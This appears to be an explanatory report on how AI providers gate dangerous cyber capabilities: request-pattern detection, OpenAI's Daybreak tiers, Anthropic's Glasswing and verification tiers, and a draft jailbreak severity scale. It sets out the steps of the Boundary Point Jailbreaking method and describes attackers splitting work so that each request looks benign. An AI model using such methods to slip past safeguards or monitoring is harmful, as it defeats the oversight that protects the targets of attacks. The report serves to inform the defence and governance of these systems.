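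GTG-1002 also split up its work, and Anthropic says each part looked legitimate on its own. But the group sent the parts to Claude, so Anthropic had enough of them in its records to reconstruct much of the campaign. Anthropic could not have done this if the group had sent the revealing parts to another company's model.

### Why detection usually comes late

A single request often carries too little evidence to act on, but evidence adds up. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. One such request doubles the odds that its sender is an attacker, from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If each further request were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds after *n* requests would be

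odds after *n* requests = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

where *r* is how many times likelier an attacker is to send such a request. With *r* = 2, the sender is more likely than not to be an attacker after 14 requests. With *r* = 1.1, it takes 97.

In practice it usually takes more, because requests from the same person are not independent. An honest tester who scans one server will probably scan fifty. Providers therefore look for other evidence, such as several accounts that share a payment method or are active at the same moments. For the distillation campaigns, Anthropic also compared IP addresses and heard from other companies that had seen the same actors. A single prompt about data analysis would not reveal a campaign, but the company could recognise one when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

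A provider has already answered most of the suspicious requests by the time it has counted enough of them to notice a pattern. It then needs time to investigate, because most flags are false. Attackers can do a lot in that time. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals took about three hours to go from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems. In another case, attackers began taking data in bulk within hours of getting in. A team that takes ten days to map an operation can warn the victims and stop further attacks, but it cannot recover data already stolen.

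Harm from distillation builds up more slowly, so catching it partway through is more useful. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax still kept the answers it had already collected. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a provider needs weeks to recognise a pattern, the other company may already have copied much of what was new.

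The September advisory recommended that providers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Providers could do this before they were certain about a customer, and it would make the copied answers less useful. But The Next Web pointed out that customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

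## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: checking who the user is

A provider can also check people before giving them a dual-use capability, rather than wait for suspicious patterns in their requests. OpenAI does this with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. People and organisations that pass get models that refuse fewer security requests, while everyone else keeps the standard safeguards.

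### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI already had an identity check for some customers. In April 2025 it said that organisations would have to verify themselves before using its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covered organisations, not individual users.

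Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI held back its riskier security uses and delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it wanted to reduce the friction its safeguards caused for honest security work. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and a small number of organisations got more permissive models.

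On April 14, OpenAI added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It refuses less than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can search compiled programs for flaws without the source code, a use Anthropic still blocks for the public. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use the new model at first. OpenAI also gave it to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, which was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) saw less of a difference, noting that a photo of an ID was enough for OpenAI's basic level but anyone who wanted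 the best tools still had to apply separately.

OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on August 10. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that all the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI began requiring individual members to log in with a physical security key on September 1, although its help pages now give existing members until October 1.

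OpenAI's models have meanwhile become more dangerous. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for handling hazardous capabilities, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, released to the public in September, was the first model rated Critical, the level above. GPT-6 Cyber, released to a few customers on November 5, is also rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers can use Astra too, so Trusted Access mostly determines how much a model will refuse to do for a given customer.

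### What an applicant must show

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Before starting the identity check, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login rules, and register a physical security key and a second secure way to sign in. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the verification firm Persona runs the check, which combines a government ID with other know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of the person's device. OpenAI then reviews the application and may reject it.

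A company applies through an administrator, who identifies the organisation, explains what it wants to use the models for, and personally passes a government ID check. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay version of the application page, sets out the terms. The company promises that its answers are true, that only its own staff will have access, and that they will use it only for authorised defensive work. It must report any suspected misuse of its login details, and OpenAI can suspend it without a refund. If someone uses the company's access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the company must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the company's liability do not apply. That liability gives the company a strong financial reason to supervise its staff.

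Once a company is approved, its administrators choose which employees or API projects get access. The company may not use that access in products for its own customers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, allows organisations to attest that their own login system resists phishing (in which a fake website tricks people into handing over their passwords) instead of giving everyone a hardware key. For GPT-6 Cyber, a company also needs separate approval and has to list the IP addresses from which it will send API requests.

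### What each tier unlocks

Like Anthropic, OpenAI screens requests with classifiers and also trains the model itself to refuse. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and to perform better at some hacking tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

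| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI intends Blue for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating break-ins, whereas a penetration tester needs Red. The test measured only how often the models complied, not how good their work was.

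An example from May shows the limits at that time. OpenAI asked for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not help run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for attacking the live website and tested it on a local copy. The request named the target but included no evidence that its owner had agreed.

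By late November, according to OpenAI, the tiers worked as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
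| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

An attacker who got the highest level of access would gain a great deal. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it.

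### What each check proves

None of these checks answers all three questions about a user: who they are, what they have permission to do, and what they intend.

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Who applied for access | Whether they have permission for a particular job, and what they plan to do |
| Hardware key | That whoever logs in has the registered key | Whether the owner has lent it to someone |
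| Company details and the administrator's ID | That a real organisation is applying | Whether everyone who works there is honest |
| Employer's approval of an employee | That the employee may do security work for this employer | Whether the owner of the target system has agreed to a test |
| Description of the planned work | What the applicant says they will do | Whether it is true |
| List of IP addresses | That API requests come from an approved network | Which person or program on that network sent them |

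The hardware key protects an account after OpenAI has approved it. When a user registers the key, the key creates two matching codes, keeps the private one and gives OpenAI the public one. At each login, OpenAI's server sends a new random number, the key signs it with the private code, and the server checks the signature against the public code. A thief who knows the password still cannot log in without the key, and a fake site cannot reuse the signature because it is valid only for OpenAI's real website. OpenAI also requires a type of key whose private code cannot be copied to another device.

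But the key proves only that someone has it, and the account's owner could hand it to a friend or sell it. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* also warned of session theft, in which an attacker takes over a connection after the real user has logged in. Programs that use the API can't touch a hardware key each time they send a request. The list of IP addresses for GPT-6 Cyber helps with this, because a criminal with a stolen API key, like those in the ShinyHunters case, would also have to send requests from inside the victim's network.

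An employer's approval is the closest the programme comes to checking authorisation. If a bank gives an employee access to test the bank's own systems, the employer owns the target, so its approval is good evidence that the testing is authorised. When a consulting firm approves an employee, the permission has to come from the firm's client, but OpenAI does not ask the client and relies on the firm's promise to attack only systems it has permission to test.

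OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could stop it from moving from a client's test server onto a neighbouring machine. It does not help if the user lies about what they are authorised to test, because the model would then stay within limits that a criminal had chosen.

### Monitoring and data retention

OpenAI keeps watching customers after it approves them, because what they do with the models is its only real evidence of their intent. It can block individual requests even from organisations with Red. A suspension for suspicious activity can last up to seven days, according to OpenAI, though the customer can ask support to end it sooner. OpenAI suspends a single user, rather than the whole organisation, only after warnings and a human review. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from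 users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Much of this depends on stored records. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers. They may have good reasons, since a security team's prompts can contain details of flaws it has not yet fixed. But OpenAI then has no past conversations to review. In April it warned that these customers might face limits on its more permissive models. It was especially worried about sales through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who the user is and what the request is for.

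Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers have to arrange it separately. To compensate for the missing records, OpenAI checks these customers' requests more strictly as they arrive and may cut off an answer partway through. For GPT-6 Cyber, these customers also have to set up a system called Private Safety Processing. Live checks are still weaker against attacks spread over many requests.

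### What verification adds

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks can still make misuse rarer and easier to investigate.

One benefit of checking identity is that it deters some attackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people want the less restricted models and 100 of them are attackers. If a passport requirement deters 90 of the attackers and 500 of the honest applicants, 10 attackers remain among 9,410 people, and their share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The remaining 10 would probably be the most capable, because a spy agency can supply a convincing identity and a teenager usually cannot. The requirement would also leave 500 honest people without the models.

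Verification also makes users easier to trace. If a victim finds that an attack came through a verified account, the police have a name and perhaps an address. This is most likely to deter employees and professional testers, who could lose their careers or go to prison. It does much less to deter state-sponsored hackers whose governments will not hand them over, or attackers who used stolen documents to get verified.

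Checking identity also makes it harder to return after a ban. If OpenAI caught an attacker once a week, the attacker would need 52 identities that pass the check to keep going for a year. The resellers in the distillation campaigns replaced banned accounts as fast as Anthropic closed them, which would be expensive if each new account needed another such identity.

No public figures show how large these effects are. OpenAI has published how often its models comply with advanced requests, but its announcements and help pages don't include how many applicants it has rejected or how many verified users it has caught misusing a model. They do describe one failure of the checks, a technical fault in the verification process that led OpenAI to withdraw Daybreak Blue from the affected people and tell them to reapply. OpenAI apologised but did not disclose how many people lost access or whether the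 fault had let in anyone it should have rejected.

### Objections to the checks

The identity check raises a privacy concern because it lets OpenAI connect a person's legal name with everything they ask about breaking into computers. A court could demand those records, or a thief could steal them. The identity documents are also valuable to criminals. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a break-in at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. OpenAI's check is optional, and people who decline it can still use ChatGPT with standard safeguards, but a security researcher who declines gives up the part of the service most useful in their work.

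Other people are willing to take the check but cannot pass it. Daybreak is not available in every region, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, reported that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Forrester pointed out that hardware keys cost money, are hard to get in some countries, and can be difficult to use for people with limited vision or dexterity. Even a researcher who does good work is shut out if Persona doesn't accept their identity document.

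Independent researchers have a further disadvantage. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals as well as organisations. According to its help page, individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few have access as exceptions. Someone who works alone to find flaws and report them to the companies responsible can therefore apply only for Blue, which does not relax the newest models' restrictions. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

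OpenAI has tried to make access cheaper. Yubico, which makes security keys, sells them to members in discounted pairs, and in September it extended the offer to ten more countries (Yubico, 2026). That month, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This should help a hospital or water company with a small budget, but it does not solve the access problem for a lone researcher who works for neither, or whose country is excluded.

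Critics can also ask why a private company should decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI itself wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria and automated checks. But it now considers, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which calls for judgement and probably favours well-known companies. Applicants who fail verification may be able to try again, but support staff cannot overturn or explain the result.

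Governments could make these decisions instead, but the June order against Anthropic showed how abruptly they can act. Officials have influenced OpenAI's choices too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to officials. A company will probably still make the first decision, because it runs the service and has to respond within hours when something goes wrong. It could publish its criteria, give reasons for rejections and let someone outside hear appeals.

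Stolen and rented identities are harder to deal with. A hardware key stops a thief from logging in to a researcher's account with a stolen password, but not from applying with the researcher's stolen documents and registering a new key. Comparing a selfie with the ID photo makes that more difficult, but it cannot detect someone who passes the check honestly and then rents out the account. To catch this, OpenAI would have to notice a change in how the account is used, such as new working hours or unfamiliar targets. Verification still helps, because the person who rented out the account has given their real name and can be held responsible.

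### Proving a fact without giving a name

Some of the privacy problem could disappear if people could prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person. They were mainly concerned that AI would make it cheap to run huge numbers of fake accounts.

An issuer, such as a government office, would first check that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person would keep the credential on their phone or another device. When they signed up for a service, the device would prove that it held a valid credential without revealing which one. The issuer would not learn where the person had used the credential, and two services could not tell that they shared a customer, even if they compared records.

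The service still needs to recognise someone who comes back. In a common design, the device combines a secret number in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym:

pseudonym = *H*(secret number, name of service)

*H* is a hash function, like the one that apps use to make safety identifiers. OpenAI would see the same pseudonym whenever that person opened an account, while Anthropic would see a different one. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has certified, without revealing the secret.

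With such a system, OpenAI could ban a person without knowing their name, and that person could not come back under a new email address. Someone who wanted 20,000 accounts would need credentials from thousands of people, even if everyone could get one from each of a few issuers. Other credentials could prove an attribute in the same way, such as being over 18 or holding a security qualification. In June 2026, Anthropic could have used a credential based on passport and immigration records to check whether a user was a foreign person under the export rules without learning anything else about them, but millions of Americans would have needed one before the order arrived.

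Like a passport, the credential would not show what its holder was authorised to do or intended to do. Holders could also lend or sell their credentials, or let an AI agent use them all day. Anonymity would add a new problem, because if OpenAI knew only a pseudonym, it could close the account after an attack but could not tell the police who had used it.

A system could restore some traceability by letting a court order the issuer to reveal a user's name. Users would then have to trust the issuer and the courts to use that power only in serious cases. Security researchers who fear their own government may have little reason to trust them.

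## Project Glasswing and other releases to chosen organisations

OpenAI lets anyone apply for Trusted Access and then checks them. A provider can also release a model only to a short list of organisations it already trusts, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic only had to decide whether it trusted about 50 organisations, most of them well known, rather than find the attackers among millions of strangers.

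### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on April 7. The 11 launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected members to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, examine compiled programs and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic's classifiers still block the last two uses for the public.

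Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used that flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and some of them might be less careful. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

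On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where losing control of the code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

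Members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company believes the true impact is at least five times higher. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws now took longer than finding them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

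### One model in two versions

Limiting a model to a short list of organisations protects the public from its hacking abilities, but also stops them from using it for anything else. Anthropic released the same model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which meant it could give everyone most of the model's abilities and keep the most dangerous ones for approved users.

Fable 5.2's safeguards only slightly lower its performance on work they rarely affect. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

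Anthropic can also lift the safeguards for one field at a time. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic still blocks dangerous biology requests from approved security teams. Each group gets only the dual-use capability its work requires, so a stolen account or a dishonest employee can do less damage.

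The pairing continued with versions 5.1 and 5.2. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 followed on November 9. Mythos also became much cheaper. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

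### How organisations apply for Mythos now

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had loosened safeguards only on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The details below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

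| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
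| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. Applicants for the Red Team tier must prove more than their identity. A company that wants to test its own systems must name its testing team, prove it has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can submit a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

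These documents come closer to showing authorisation than a passport does, but Anthropic still relies on the company's promise that it has permission for each job. Firms that want to use the models on clients' systems need separate approval. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model, and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

### How the list helped in the June shutdown

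When the export control directive arrived on June 12, Anthropic already had the kind of list that *Deployment corrections* recommends drawing up before an emergency. It still had to cut off every Glasswing member, because the list named organisations while the order concerned the nationality of the people using the model. Many members were also based abroad.

On June 26, officials let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, regardless of their employees' nationality. The list became useful then because officials could now consider the organisations by name.

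As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed to be safe for the public, stayed offline until July 1. This order makes sense if officials judged the risk by who would use the model. They could assess a bank or a power company, but for Fable 5 they needed confidence that its safeguards would hold against anyone with an account.

Officials restored only part of the list at first. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to bring back the other American members and the members abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He warned that the department could reimpose the controls.

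### GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration had requested the limit and approved the customers, whom OpenAI did not name. In its system card, OpenAI said only that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Probably OpenAI proposed the names and officials could object to them.

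OpenAI did not think Sol crossed the company's own risk threshold, though it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks, and by late November customers could use Sol without special approval, under standard safeguards.

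On September 30, Google announced it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public "for now" and release it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Who chose the users | Number of users | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | Anthropic, which later consulted the US government on new members | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic never planned a public release; the public got Fable 5 nine weeks later |
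| Claude Mythos 5 after the shutdown, June 26 | The US government approved them | More than 100 US organisations | The government's limit lasted four days; Anthropic's own continued |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | The US government approved them | About 20 customers | OpenAI expected weeks; the limit had ended by late November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 30 | Google | A limited group | Google set it "for now" |

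Limiting a release to chosen organisations for a few weeks gives testers time to find problems before the public gets the model, but that isn't long enough for a water company to repair years of neglected software. Glasswing's members had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out, and they still have access to a less restricted model than the public can use.

### Defenders outside the list

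Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand of those who need the tools.

The programme also helped organisations that weren't part of it. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. But the chosen organisations were unlikely to check a booking system that a small hospital had commissioned from a local programmer. Small security firms without the model also had to compete for clients with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had it.

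Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the company's first answer, which was to offer security products that run Mythos in the background. The user submits code and gets back a list of flaws or suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Claude Security, which works this way, began using Mythos 5 on August 21. The company also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid out in credits.

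This arrangement reduces the risk without identifying every user more closely, but a list of flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. If the thief could get the stolen code into such a scan, they would learn where the flaws were and how severe Anthropic's system rated each one. They would still need more skill or a different model to write the exploit.

In October, Anthropic added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help companies protect the control systems of power grids and water supplies. The new Defense tier also lets independent researchers apply for Mythos. They still cannot use it for penetration testing, which requires the Red Team tier, and only organisations can join that. A small firm without accreditation needs at least two certified testers, so a consultant who works alone cannot qualify.

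Access for defenders outside the United States depends on the US government as well as Anthropic. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, but the June 26 approval covered only American organisations. The government also helps review every application for the Specialized tier, so American officials will have a say in whether a foreign grid operator can use Mythos for the most dangerous tests of its own network.

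### Who gets to choose

Companies spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security firms used to compete mainly on their staff, data and equipment, but now they also need access to the best models. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while making money from them.

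Anthropic also has business ties to some of the companies it chose, including its investor Amazon. Any sensible list of companies that run critical software would include Amazon, so its inclusion does not show favouritism. The risk of favouritism is greater when Anthropic has to choose between two little-known, medium-sized security firms.

Published requirements make such choices easier to challenge, because a rejected firm can compare its evidence with what Anthropic asks for. But Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

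When the government chooses, politics can affect the result. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding "who's in and who's out" company by company, with no law or oversight. Officials have intelligence that a provider lacks, and their suspicions about a South Korean telecommunications firm with access to Mythos may have been justified. But an excluded company has little chance to respond to suspicions it hasn't been told about.

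### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A small group without Anthropic's approval got access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day the company announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group had met in a private online forum. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

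One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the group used that person's access and guessed where the model was. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* said the group had guessed the model's web address, and criticised Anthropic for relying on a contractor's environment rather than technical controls.

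Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That claim came from Bloomberg's source, and outsiders cannot check it. The other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg, so they add little independent evidence. But the demonstration is hard to explain if the group had no access, and Anthropic did not deny the report. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published, which suggests Anthropic had not noticed the access in two weeks.

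Anthropic presumably knew who the contractor was and had given them access to some of its systems for their work. That access did not authorise them to use Mythos, let alone share it. Anthropic had no reason to know who the others were.

The same thing could happen at any member organisation, because a short list of organisations can be a long list of people. Suppose 200 organisations each give 25 employees access, which makes 5,000 people. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of their account, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is

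1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%

With 75 employees at each organisation, it rises to about 78%. The rates are invented, but they show why Anthropic caps the number of users in its two higher tiers. Anthropic also requires organisations in those tiers to run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. These rules apply to organisations that join the programme, but the group in April got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

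## A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is

When someone gets past a model's safeguards, the provider and the government have to decide how serious that is. In June 2026 they had no shared way to judge this. Anthropic called the Amazon finding narrow and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. CNAS noted that the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both claims could be true, since one was about what the jailbreak could do and the other was about who had reported it, but neither settled whether a shutdown was justified.

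Such judgements will come up often, because nobody expects to eliminate jailbreaks. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

Attackers' methods have also improved. A refusal doesn't show an attacker how close an attempt came to working. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around this, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker takes a large batch of harmful prompts and randomly distorts their text until some get past the safeguards. The same attack text is attached to every prompt, and the attacker rewrites it to raise the share of prompts that get through. Then the attacker reduces the distortion a little and repeats these steps. By the end the prompts are readable again, and the attack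 text alone gets them past the safeguards.

CNAS reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The government did not order that model off the market, but two months later it issued the export order over a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Anthropic considered narrow. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the two differently, since the model underlying Fable 5 was much better at hacking. Without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, outsiders could not tell whether that was why officials issued the order.

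### Anthropic's draft scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Amazon is therefore helping to write the rules for grading findings like its own. The scale covers only cybersecurity and grades a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
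|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no gain over tools such as public scanners | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
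| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Full score: already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain is about hacking, and measures whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization is mainly about skill with language models. A jailbreak might take weeks of clever prompting and produce an attack that few human experts could write, or it might take one sentence and produce something from a textbook. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick them out.

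The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". On such a scale, adding scores amounts to multiplying risks. If every extra point multiplied the danger by some number *k*, then

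danger ∝ *k*^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability) = *k*^gain × *k*^breadth × *k*^ease × *k*^discoverability

This makes sense, because a technique that works on twice as many targets and reaches twice as many attackers could do about four times as much harm. But a sum would also give points for breadth, ease and discoverability to a harmless prompt that is famous and that anyone can use, even if it reveals only what a free scanner would find. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if the capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

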